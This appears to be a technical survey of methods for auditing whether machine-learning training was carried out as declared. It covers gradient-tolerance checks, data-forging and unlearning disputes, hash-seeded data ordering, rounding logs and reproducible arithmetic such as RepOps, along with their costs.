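To set the bounds, Su and colleagues train honestly for a short time and replay those steps on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They record the largest difference for each gradient entry, and the percentiles of these differences form the raw bound. To detect cheating, they multiply this bound by three as a safety margin. For large networks, the auditor can check a random sample of the entries. On the main language model, sampling 200,000 of about 25 million entries gave nearly the same bound and reduced the comparison time from about 7 seconds to 0.04.

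The main test of honest runs used two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). Su and colleagues calibrated the raw bound on the first 100 steps of each run and applied it to the next 3,000. The bound wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of those steps. At that rate, 50 independent replays would reject an honest trainer about 20% of the time, which is a good reason for the safety margin.

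Even with the margin, a bound reused on different data can reject honest segments. A bound calibrated on a collection of mathematics problems and multiplied by three rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a collection of general instructions. When calibrated on the general instructions, it rejected no honest segments from the mathematics problems. Changing the type of GPU in the replay caused no rejections, and changing the text length or the trained layers caused at most 0.1%.

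Honest gradient differences were usually largest early in training. A bound based on the early steps is therefore unlikely to reject honest work later on, but by then it is looser than necessary. OVIG's fixed bound shares this weakness with the fixed tolerances that Fang and colleagues criticised.

Su and colleagues then tested four kinds of dishonest training, in which the provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated at lower precision than declared, or slightly changed the input. They altered 200 of 1,000 segments, with segment lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps. OVIG rejected every altered segment and no honest ones. In single-step segments, the gradient differences were typically at least 700 times the bound, so an auditor who replays an affected segment can easily tell these shortcuts from rounding.

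### When the snapshots are further apart

In a harder test, a provider who knew how the check works tried to change particular predictions as much as possible while staying within the tolerance. For each of three models, the targets were the 100 predictions, out of 10,000 examples, that the honestly trained model got right by the smallest margins, so they were relatively easy to change. With no check, the manipulation succeeded on 86% of the targets for Qwen3-4B and on all of them for BERT-large and ResNet-152.

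Su and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of steps between the snapshots. They compared OVIG with a check of the distance between the weights, modelled on proof-of-learning. The table gives the share of targets that the provider changed without failing the check.

| Steps between snapshots | Weight distance, Qwen3-4B | Weight distance, BERT-large | Weight distance, ResNet-152 | OVIG, all three models |
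|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 97% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 7% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 10% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 19% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

The weight-distance check uses the largest distance between two honest replays as its tolerance. Rounding differences grow over longer segments, so snapshots spaced further apart require a larger tolerance, which leaves more room for manipulation. On Qwen3-4B, the check worked for very short segments but was useless at 2,000 steps. The effect varies a lot between models. The provider never changed more than 11% of the BERT-large targets, but it changed most of the ResNet-152 targets even when the auditor had a snapshot of every step.

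With 100 targets per model, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. But the attempts against OVIG did not come close to succeeding. For Qwen3-4B with single-step segments, the median change was roughly 1/70,000 of what the provider needed to alter the prediction.

For the same model, Su and colleagues also tried two checks that do not compare replayed weights or gradients. The memorisation test allowed 86% of the manipulations, the same share as with no check. A test that compared the model's behaviour with that of six honestly trained copies allowed 64%. Overall accuracy did not reveal the manipulation either. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-4B and ResNet-152, the provider changed all ten chosen predictions in each model, and accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

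Su and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival checks to compare kinds of evidence rather than complete systems. Their weight-distance check uses one fixed tolerance for each spacing, although Fang and colleagues had recommended four years earlier that the tolerance scale with the size of the update. A better weight check might therefore perform better than the table suggests. The zeros for OVIG come from only one type of adaptive manipulation, and a provider with a different strategy might be able to deviate further while staying within the bounds.

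### What the audit costs and where it stops

An audit needs much less storage when the snapshots are farther apart. For a million-step run that fine-tunes about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, Su and colleagues estimate that the provider would have to store about 100 terabytes if it saved a snapshot at every step, but about 50 gigabytes if it saved one every 2,000 steps.

At that wider spacing, the audit adds an estimated 14.3% to the computation of the run, assuming that a committee of five auditors replays 5% of the segments and that training uses plain SGD. The estimate does not include calibrating the bounds. The increase would be 3.1% if the committee replayed 1% of the segments and 28.4% if it replayed 10%.

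These figures may be too low. Each of the five members replays every chosen segment, so at 5% their replays add up to a quarter of the training steps. The overhead could be only 14.3% if a replayed step took much less computation than an original one.

All the language-model experiments involved fine-tuning, often of a small part of the network. In one honest run, about a billion parameters of Qwen3-4B were trainable and the gradient differences stayed within the raw bound, but there is no comparable test of training a large model from scratch. The bound comes from measurements, and Su and colleagues have no proof that honest training will always stay within it or that harmful changes will always exceed it. They warn that it may fail after a substantial change to the model, the software or the hardware. Their analysis does not cover attacks on the optimiser state.

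The gradient comparison also doesn't change the chance that an altered segment is replayed. With a snapshot every 2,000 steps, a million-step run has 500 segments. The committee replays 25 of them, so a provider who alters one segment has a 95% chance of escaping detection. To make up for this, OVIG requires the provider to pay a deposit, which is lost if any replayed segment fails.

In their example, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable when the committee replays 5% of the segments. By their formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance that an honest run fails, every dollar the provider gains from cheating beyond saved computing time adds about $21 to the required deposit. The deposit may be acceptable when the provider's motive is to save on computing time, but if a backdoor in a bank's model were worth $1 million to the provider, the deposit would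 have to be about $21 million.

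## Could a different training history have produced the same snapshots?

If a replay matches the reported snapshot, the declared examples can produce that step. But other examples might produce it too, and in that case the auditor can't determine by recomputation which ones the trainer used. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if different values always lead to different observations. Here the quantity is the training data, and the observations are the snapshots.

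### When two batches give the same update

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which estimates the average of some numbers. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the gradient is θ − x, and the gradient of a batch is θ minus the batch's mean. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} both have mean 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves θ from 0 to 0.3, and both give the same update from any other starting value. Even with exact arithmetic and a snapshot of every step, an auditor can't tell whether the trainer used the number 5.

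A forger who already has the snapshots needs much less than this, because the forged data only has to match those snapshots. In the toy network that predicts y as θx, the invented example with x = 1 and y = 6.2 moved θ from 1 to 1.52, just as the two genuine examples did, even though it would have given a different result from them starting at θ = 2.

Such coincidences are easy with one parameter, because each gradient is a single number. In a larger network, two batches have to agree on every entry of the gradient. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proves that two different single examples never give the same gradient in fully connected classifiers, where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. This is because the gradient for each weight in the first layer equals the gradient for the unit's bias (a constant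 added to its input) multiplied by the input value. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore recovers the input, provided that at least one of the bias gradients isn't zero.

Averaging over a batch removes this protection. A batch of b examples with d input values each contains db numbers that could be different. To leave the gradient unchanged, it is enough for the changes to satisfy d₁(d + b) linear equations, where d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. If

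db > d₁(d + b),

infinitely many batches have the same gradient. The pictures of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, have 784 pixels each. With 32 pictures and 8 hidden units, there are 25,088 numbers and only 6,528 equations. With 100 hidden units, the condition holds only for batches of at least 115 pictures. If the first layer has as many units as there are inputs, it never holds, although matching batches might still exist for other reasons.

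But most of these solutions aren't valid pictures, because a pixel can take only 256 values. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid one, and they conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. Text is also discrete, so a forger would probably face the same obstacle with a language model, though the proofs don't cover that case.

### Why an approximate match may be enough

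An auditor who allows for rounding accepts batches that match only approximately. Let g be the average gradient of the true batch and g′ that of a false one, both at the reported parameters θ(t). Under plain SGD, the false batch passes a one-step replay if

η‖g − g′‖ ≤ τ,

where τ is the auditor's tolerance. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), one dataset forges another if its batches pass in this way at every step. The false history keeps all the genuine snapshots and changes only the batches. Small mismatches don't build up, because the auditor starts each replay from a reported snapshot.

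Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning against a thief who has only the finished model and must invent its entire training history. A trainer who wants to hide the use of a record already has the real history and needs to change only the steps that used that record. In the 200-epoch ResNet-20 run, that would be one step per epoch, or 200 of 78,000. An auditor who replayed 50 random steps would have about a 12% chance of picking at least one of them.

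Thudi and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, a substitute almost always exists. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the probability that the update from a batch of b examples lies at least r away from the mean is at most

σ²/(br²).

Two batches that are both within r of the mean are within 2r of each other. For any r > 0, the probability that two batches are more than 2r apart falls to zero as the batch size b grows. An auditor could therefore mistake one dataset for another from the same source, even if the two share no examples.

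At tolerances close to rounding error, though, the guarantee requires extremely large batches. If σ is 0.01 and the tolerance is 10^−6, then r is half the tolerance, and a batch needs ten billion examples to bring the bound down to 4%. The bound applies to batches drawn at random, and a forger who searches for a good match can do better. In experiments with LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST, Thudi and colleagues found substitutes with errors below 10^−4, and about 10^−6 for large batches. Substitutes from a pool of 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data, also stayed below 10^−4, so at that tolerance a trainer could claim to have deleted nearly the whole dataset.

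### Claims of deletion and non-use

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is called machine unlearning, and the surest way to do it is to retrain without the record. Faster methods edit the weights and count as successful if the result is close to what retraining could have produced. Thudi and colleagues object that if training without the record could also have led to the current weights, the model already meets this definition, and the trainer could claim success without changing anything. They conclude that a trainer cannot prove deletion with the weights or a log. It can only show that it followed a suitable procedure, which requires outside scrutiny.

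*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies the same idea to disputes over whether a record was in the training data. When someone uses a membership inference test to argue that it was, the trainer answers with a log that doesn't contain it. The researchers produced logs that passed their own check for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST and 87.8% in CIFAR-10.

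The method failed for outliers, and the researchers proved a version of this limit for linear models. This is consistent with Michel and colleagues' finding that an example is easiest to detect when its gradient differs greatly from typical ones. A trainer would therefore find it harder to plausibly deny training on a rare medical case than on an ordinary one.

Kong and colleagues argue that such a log raises a reasonable doubt, so an accuser couldn't win in court with the membership test alone. The log shows that the trainer could have reached the model without training on the record, but it can't prove that the trainer did so.

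One way to avoid the problem is to examine the model's outputs instead of its training history. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also considers definitions of unlearning based on retraining to be generally impossible to audit. It instead proposes a criterion that requires the model's outputs to be statistically independent of the removed information. That may be enough for a person who wants their data to have no further influence, but a copyright holder couldn't use it to find out whether the trainer used a book.

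### The case that steps are unforgeable

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) argue that a close match is not enough. They give conditions under which no other set of examples leads to exactly the same parameters, and an auditor can check these conditions efficiently on a real snapshot. Every snapshot they sampled met the conditions, including ones that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training and produce clearly different final models. A trainer who had really used the false batches would therefore have ended up with a different model, even if each false step passes when replayed on its own.

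One simple such condition is that the gradients of all the available examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then only one batch can have a given average gradient. The gradients of several examples can't be linearly independent if the model has only one parameter, but they can be if it has more parameters than there are examples. Two identical copies of an example violate the condition, but it hardly matters which copy the trainer used, since the model learns the same thing from either.

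In the summary of a 2023 talk on this work, Baluta suggests that a court could use such a test to decide whether an AI company trained on an artist's work. Suliman and colleagues see two limits. The argument for zero tolerance assumes that the auditor has the trainer's original hardware, software and seeds. The proof covers substitutes from the existing data, but not newly invented examples.

### Which side is right at which tolerance

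Suliman and colleagues then compared the errors of forged batches with rounding error. They trained four small networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, replayed single steps ten times, and recorded the largest difference. They then tried the published forging methods on the same runs.

Forgeries that replaced a whole batch never passed. Their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error in 32-bit training and in float16, a 16-bit format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits, their errors were about 100 times the largest rounding error.

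Replacing one example is much easier. If g* is the gradient of the hidden example and g′ that of its substitute, the update changes by only (η/b)‖g* − g′‖. The substitute passes if

‖g* − g′‖ ≤ bτ/η.

The table shows this formula's results for LeNet, with a batch size of 100 and the learning rate of 0.01 that Suliman and colleagues used. The results assume the auditor sets the tolerance equal to the largest rounding error.

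| Training and replay | Largest rounding error in one step | Largest gradient difference that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU, deterministic settings | 0 | 0 |
| Same GPU, ordinary settings | 10^−8 | 0.0001 |
| Different GPU, ordinary settings | 10^−7 | 0.001 |
| Different GPU, deterministic settings | 10^−6 | 0.01 |
| float16 | 9 × 10^−6 | 0.09 |
| bfloat16 | 7 × 10^−5 | 0.7 |

An example that the network has already learnt well has a small gradient, so replacing it with another well-learnt example barely changes the update. Consistent with this, the measured replacement errors were smallest for examples with a low loss. Replacing a single example gave an error between ten and nearly 100,000 times the rounding error, depending on the example and the stage of training. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the replacement and rounding errors were sometimes about the same size.

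The methods couldn't find good substitutes early in training, when losses are high. That helps the auditor if the run had many epochs, because the trainer has to replace the record every time it appears, including in the first epoch. But a language model may train on each text only once. If that happens late in the run, the trainer has to change only one step, when substitutes are probably easier to find.

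Both sides of the dispute are right, but at different tolerances. Thudi and colleagues report an error of 10^−6, which would pass at a tolerance of 10^−5 and fail at 10^−7. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures rounding errors of 10^−8 on an RTX 4090 and sets the tolerance there. If an honest trainer had used a Tesla V100, the errors could reach 10^−6 and the auditor would reject the run. Raising the tolerance to 10^−6 lets the honest trainer pass, but also lets a forger's errors be a hundred times as large.

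These comparisons replay one step, but most transcripts have hundreds or thousands of steps between snapshots. A single replaced record, like a swap of two batches, is harder to distinguish from rounding error over a long segment. Even if rounding errors of 10^−7 per step pointed in random directions and didn't grow, they would add up to about 3 × 10^−6 over 1,000 steps, so a replacement is probably easier to hide in a long segment than the table suggests.

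Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how quickly substitutes become scarce as the tolerance falls. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the volume of possible examples whose gradient matches the target within a small tolerance τ is at most of the order of

τ^((d−r)/2),

where d is the number of input values and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. For linear regression, r is 2. With ten input values, a tolerance ten times stricter therefore makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. A randomly drawn example is very unlikely to be a substitute, so Dixit and colleagues expect forgers to need unnatural data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests on the batches.

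This conclusion depends on the data being spread out, but real datasets contain many near-copies. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic system for checking deletion claims, considers forgers who replace a record with its nearest neighbour of the same class, which is highly effective when the neighbour has almost the same gradient. Choosing batches with publicly verifiable randomness makes it harder to assemble a convenient batch but doesn't prevent this swap. The system therefore also uses a similarity threshold to flag suspicious examples.

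### Fixing the order with a hash of the data

An auditor can't make every gradient unique, but can limit which histories are acceptable. A published hash tree, as in Berghoff's scheme, stops the trainer from changing the record after publication. It doesn't stop the trainer from preparing a false record first and publishing that. Choi and colleagues address this by making the run itself depend on the data. Before training, the trainer computes the seed

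s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand),

where d₁ to dₐ are the examples, H is a public hash function and ∘ joins the codes end to end. The trainer chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Two public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the data order. An auditor who has only the hashes of the examples can recompute s and check that it produces the reported starting weights.

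Changing one bit of one example changes its hash, and therefore the seed s. The new seed gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order of examples. If the trainer later declares a different dataset, the genuine first snapshot will not match it.

Suppose the model that estimates an average is trained on 1, 5, 7 and 9, and the seed puts them into the batches {1, 5} and {7, 9}. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.3 and then to 1.07. Afterwards the trainer claims to have used 2 and 4 in place of 1 and 5. With the old order, the false claim would produce the same values of θ, because both pairs average 3. But the new seed might give the batches {2, 9} and {4, 7}, which take θ to 0.55 and then 1.045, even if the starting value stayed the same.

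With only four numbers, 2 and 4 land together in the first batch one time in six, so the trainer could try different values of s_rand until that happens. Choi and colleagues argue that with a large dataset and many weights, finding two seeds with usefully similar orders or starting weights would take exponential time.

The seed also makes it hard to design artificial examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. The forger would need to know the weights at the step where the example will be used, but those weights depend on the seed s, which itself depends on the example.

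A trainer who claims to have retrained without a record would have to show a run whose starting weights come from the hash of the reduced dataset. The old snapshots would fail this test, however well the substitutes matched. If the trainer instead claims never to have used the record, the auditor can look for its hash among the hashes that produced the seed. But a copy with one comma changed has a different hash, so it is safer to search the data itself.

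### What the hash does not cover

The seed stops a trainer from fitting a history to the snapshots afterwards, but the trainer could still plan a substitution in advance. It could compute the seed from a clean dataset, then train on a hidden record whenever a particular declared record was due. The starting weights and the order would be correct, so the auditor could discover the switch only by replaying the step, which has the tolerance problems described above. A hidden record that passes this check has almost the same immediate effect as the declared one, but the experiments of Su and colleagues suggest that changes within a loose tolerance can be enough to alter chosen predictions.

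The hash doesn't help detect undeclared data either. A trainer could follow the declared order and add extra examples between or inside the batches without changing the seed, so small additions could still escape detection.

The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't hash answers that the model hasn't produced yet. If the data arrives in blocks, the trainer can compute a new seed for each block before training on it, but the blocks have to be large, because the trainer could search through the possible orders of a small one.

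The security argument treats the hash function H as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a random output for every new input. No real hash function does this, and Choi and colleagues leave the choice of a better-founded replacement to later work. They argue, but do not prove, that it may be hard to find a permitted starting point that leads to particular final weights. The scheme would also fail if someone could construct artificial examples that produce a chosen gradient at almost any weights the run might reach. In 2023, they knew of no way to do this.

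Finally, the trainer has to adopt the scheme before the first step. If a finished run used an ordinary seed, an auditor who wants to rule out substitutes must use a low tolerance instead. On hardware different from the trainer's, the tolerance can be zero only if the original training used exactly reproducible arithmetic.

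## Can training be made exactly repeatable, and at what cost?

If an honest replay reproduces the trainer's results bit for bit, the auditor can set the tolerance to zero, and a forger can no longer hide a changed batch among rounding errors. Deterministic settings can achieve this when the auditor has the same hardware and software as the trainer. If the auditor has a different kind of chip, the trainer can either record how its hardware rounded, so that the auditor can copy the rounding, or use software that does the arithmetic in the same order on every chip. Both methods have worked in practice, but the software made training Gensyn's Open-1B model more than five times slower than ordinary training.

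### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, and rounding usually removes them. For example, if one GPU gets 0.12701 and another 0.12699, both round to 0.13.

Rounding fails to make the two values match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the trainer's GPU gets 0.12501 and the auditor's gets 0.12499, the trainer rounds to 0.13 and the auditor to 0.12, and the runs start to diverge. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded up, and the auditor uses the log to round up too.

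But the auditor shouldn't always copy the trainer's rounding direction. Suppose the trainer gets 0.13001 and rounds down to 0.13, while the auditor gets 0.12999. Normal rounding would also give the auditor 0.13, but copying "down" would give 0.12. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the value is far enough from its rounded result, and otherwise logs that there is no direction to copy.

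Srivastava and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With the log, every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. Rounding without the log did not prevent divergence. On average, the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, although the log had 92 million entries per step for GPT-2 and 456 million for ResNet-50. With this prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

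The log is small for these models but could become very large. After compression, it took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the model's state. But each step contained only 512 tokens, and the log grows with the number of tokens. At the same rate, a step of 4.7 million tokens, as in Open-1B, would need roughly 180 gigabytes even for a model as small as GPT-2, more than ten times the size of an Open-1B snapshot with its optimiser state.

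A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the log. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the values where the auditor will follow the logged rounding, try rounding them in different directions, and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little control, because every candidate still has to follow the declared data and settings, and changing the data order alters the model more than GPU differences do, but they leave a full analysis to later work. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing one bit produced a noticeably different network, so a trainer could probably use the log to choose among many honest-looking models, much as it could by trying different seeds.

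### Finding the first disputed step

Once honest runs give identical weights, the trainer and auditor can compare hashes instead of the weights. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a suspicious auditor repeats the entire training run and builds a hash tree from its own snapshots. If the root matches the trainer's, the trainer passes. Otherwise, a binary search finds the first step at which the two runs differ.

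Suppose a run has 1,024 steps, with a hash after each, and the trainer used an undeclared batch at step 700. The two records agree through step 699 and differ from then on. At each stage, the parties compare their hashes at the midpoint of the remaining steps. The first difference is in the second half if the hashes match, and in the first half if they don't.

| Comparison | Steps covered by the hash | Result | Steps still in question |
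|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | Match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | Match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | Match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | Match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | Match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | Match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

Each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so ten are enough for 1,024 steps and 20 for about a million. A judge can then load the weights after step 699, which both sides accept, and repeat step 700 to see whose hash is correct. This also protects an honest trainer, because a false accusation will fail at that step. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

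The search reduces the judge's work, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole run. The client also has to find at least one honest auditor, and the trainer has to trust that auditor with the weights. An auditor could use the rounding log to replay only selected segments, as in the earlier schemes, but might then miss an altered one.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Even a single training step of a large model may be too much work for a judge. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A client gives the same training job to at least two providers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, the judge decides which is right. The client can act as the judge even without enough computing power to train the model.

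The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers are dishonest, the client will accept a wrong result, whether or not they agree with one another. Using separate companies only partly protects the client, because two that rent the same data centre could suffer the same fault.

The providers first look for the step where their runs diverged. Hashing every step would be slow for a large model. Arun and colleagues measured about 2.5 seconds per hash for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with its optimiser state, and about 15 seconds for an eight-billion-parameter model. The providers therefore save and hash only a few snapshots during training. In a dispute, they re-run the first segment where their hashes differ and hash more often within it.

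With 20 hashes per round, a run of 8,000 steps splits into segments of 400 steps. The providers re-run one segment and split it into segments of 20 steps, then re-run one of those with a hash after every step. They repeat 420 steps in total, about 5% of the run. With 100 hashes per round, they repeat only about 1% of the run, but the snapshots of an eight-billion-parameter model would take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

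The providers then repeat the disputed step and list its operations in a fixed order, with hashes of the numbers that go into and come out of each one. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ:

- If the operation or its connections differ, the referee checks them against the network the client specified.
- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them to the earlier operation or snapshot they came from.
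- If only the outputs differ, the referee does the operation and sees which output is correct.

By the estimate of Arun and colleagues, checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

Verde requires all honest providers to get the same bits, whatever hardware they use. Arun and colleagues wrote a library for this called RepOps ("reproducible operators"). It makes every device add numbers in the same order, which prevents rounding differences instead of correcting them afterwards.

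RepOps requires only that the terms within each sum be added one after another in a fixed order, which leaves plenty of room for parallel work. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products, so a GPU can compute thousands of entries at once, in any order.

Making training exactly repeatable slows it down, by an amount that depends heavily on the hardware and the size of the matrices. In 32-bit arithmetic, repeatable training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 data-centre GPU took 67% longer than training with PyTorch, the most common training software. On the smaller T4, it took 374% longer. The loss of parallelism matters less for large matrices, since they have enough separate entries to keep the GPU busy. Verde also needs at least two providers, so every job must run at least twice.

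Arun and colleagues prefer RepOps to rounding logs because it has no log to store, can work at lower precision, and does not rely on errors staying within the extra digits of a higher-precision format. They say the logs take 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, but that figure was measured on the 117-million-parameter version, so the larger model would need more. The 2025 version of RepOps also had a serious limitation, because it worked only when a single GPU ran the whole program.

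### How Open-1B gets the same bits on different machines

Gensyn removed that limit for Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model it trained on 48 H100 data-centre GPUs. It published a snapshot every 100 steps and a hash for every step. According to Donaghy and colleagues, anyone can replay any step exactly on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer.

RepOps computes every sum in the model in a fixed order, from the matrix multiplications to the gradients. It also always computes a × b + c as a multiplication followed by an addition, rounding after each, because a fused instruction rounds only at the end and can give a different result. For example, with three significant digits, separate operations give 0 for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, because the product, 1.0201, rounds to 1.02. A fused instruction gives 0.0001.

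Some hardware can't use the most precise convention for handling numbers, so every device has to use a less precise one to get identical results. For example, Apple GPUs replace subnormals (numbers extremely close to zero) with zero, so RepOps does the same on CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs.

Division can also make results differ in the last digit, because processors divide by 6 directly while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. To avoid this, Open-1B calculates its gradient averages by multiplication on every device.

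RepOps uses a counter-based random number generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. Each number is therefore the same however the GPU divides the work among threads. An ordinary generator computes each number from its current internal state, so its sequence can depend on that division. Open-1B has no dropout, so the generator matters mainly for the starting weights. An auditor can recompute these exactly from the seed, 42, and so detect a false claim that an already trained model was a random start.

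Open-1B also does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are exact if the total fits in the available space, so the hardware's fast units for 8-bit multiplication can add the products in any order without changing the result.

### Replaying a 48-GPU step on one device

In the main part of the run, each step used 1,152 windows of text, divided among six machines with eight GPUs each. Each GPU processed 24 windows in six groups of four. An auditor with one device does the same work in sequence:

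1. Load the parameters and optimiser state from before the step, and rebuild the 1,152 windows from the data stream.
2. Process the first GPU's six groups in order and add up their gradients.
3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs of that machine, adding each result to a running total from the first GPU to the last, and then average the total.
4. Repeat this for the other five machines.
5. Combine the six machine gradients in the order (((M0 + M1) + (M2 + M3)) + (M4 + M5)), and average again.
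6. Update the parameters and compare the hashes with the published ones.

The fifth step groups the gradients in the same way as the cluster, whose machines combined their results in pairs and then combined the pairs. The auditor can do this without holding all six gradients in memory, by adding each pair as soon as both its members are ready and keeping unfinished sums on disk.

Open-1B's hashes cover each GPU's data, gradients and optimiser state as well as the parameters. Hashing only the parameters would be a weaker check, because Open-1B stores them in bfloat16, which keeps few significant digits. Rounding the updated parameters could erase a small difference between two batches, but the difference could still show up in the gradients or the two Adam averages, which are stored in 32 bits.

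At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay such a step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Most ordinary computers would be much slower.

### What exact repetition cost Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimised PyTorch version of the same model, using the same data and batch size. The PyTorch version used 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows thousands of tokens processed per second, without hashing.

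| Machines (eight GPUs each) | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | Slowdown | RepOps, 16-bit | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 42.1 | 6.8× | 23.6 | 12.2× |
| 2 | 534 | 82.7 | 6.5× | 46.8 | 11.4× |
| 4 | 923 | 159.7 | 5.8× | 91.8 | 10.1× |
| 6 | 1,136 | 217.5 | 5.2× | 129.1 | 8.8× |

The gap narrows on larger clusters mainly because the PyTorch version lost more of its speed to the slow network between the machines. With a faster network, the slowdown would probably stay closer to the single-machine figure.

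Hashing added about 6 seconds to every step, whatever the size of the cluster. This was about 5% of the total time on one machine and 21% on six. Donaghy and colleagues report that training took about five times as long as with PyTorch, excluding hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, and PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast. At PyTorch's speed, the training would have taken about four days instead of 28. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all the time added by hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

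Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic because the 16-bit version of RepOps was so slow, but this made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch model trained with the same recipe and data order. A trainer could avoid this only by accepting the larger slowdowns in the last column. The expense also limited the amount of training. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 31.9.

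These slowdowns are much larger than the 67% in the Verde experiments, probably because Open-1B was compared with a faster baseline. That baseline used the GPU's fast 16-bit units and software tuned for them, whereas the Verde experiments compared two 32-bit programs on one GPU.

### Why repeatability on the same hardware costs less

Other developers report much lower overhead for a weaker guarantee. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training software that is deterministic and batch invariant and, by the company's own assessment, runs "with minimal performance overhead".

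Batch invariance, as *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines it, means that in a fixed hardware and software environment, the output for an example is the same, bit for bit, whatever the size of the batch, its other contents or the example's position in it. Standard software often lacks this property because it splits up sums differently when the batch size changes. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library with its own and, where possible, stopped splitting single sums across parallel parts of the GPU.

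Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* deals with the same problem in models answering questions. The company repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU and got identical bits every time. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, fixing the order of addition reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%.

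The overhead for a complete system can be higher. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an overhead of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version and 34.35% for LMSYS's own, which runs on SGLang, a program for serving language models. These figures are for generating answers, so they don't show how much overhead exact repeatability would add to a training run.

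Who can use each guarantee depends on the hardware and software it covers. DeepSeek can choose whatever order of addition suits its own GPUs, as long as it always uses the same one. RepOps needs an order and rounding rules that Apple computers, ordinary processors and data-centre GPUs can all follow, so it gives up some of the fastest methods on each. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees the same results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

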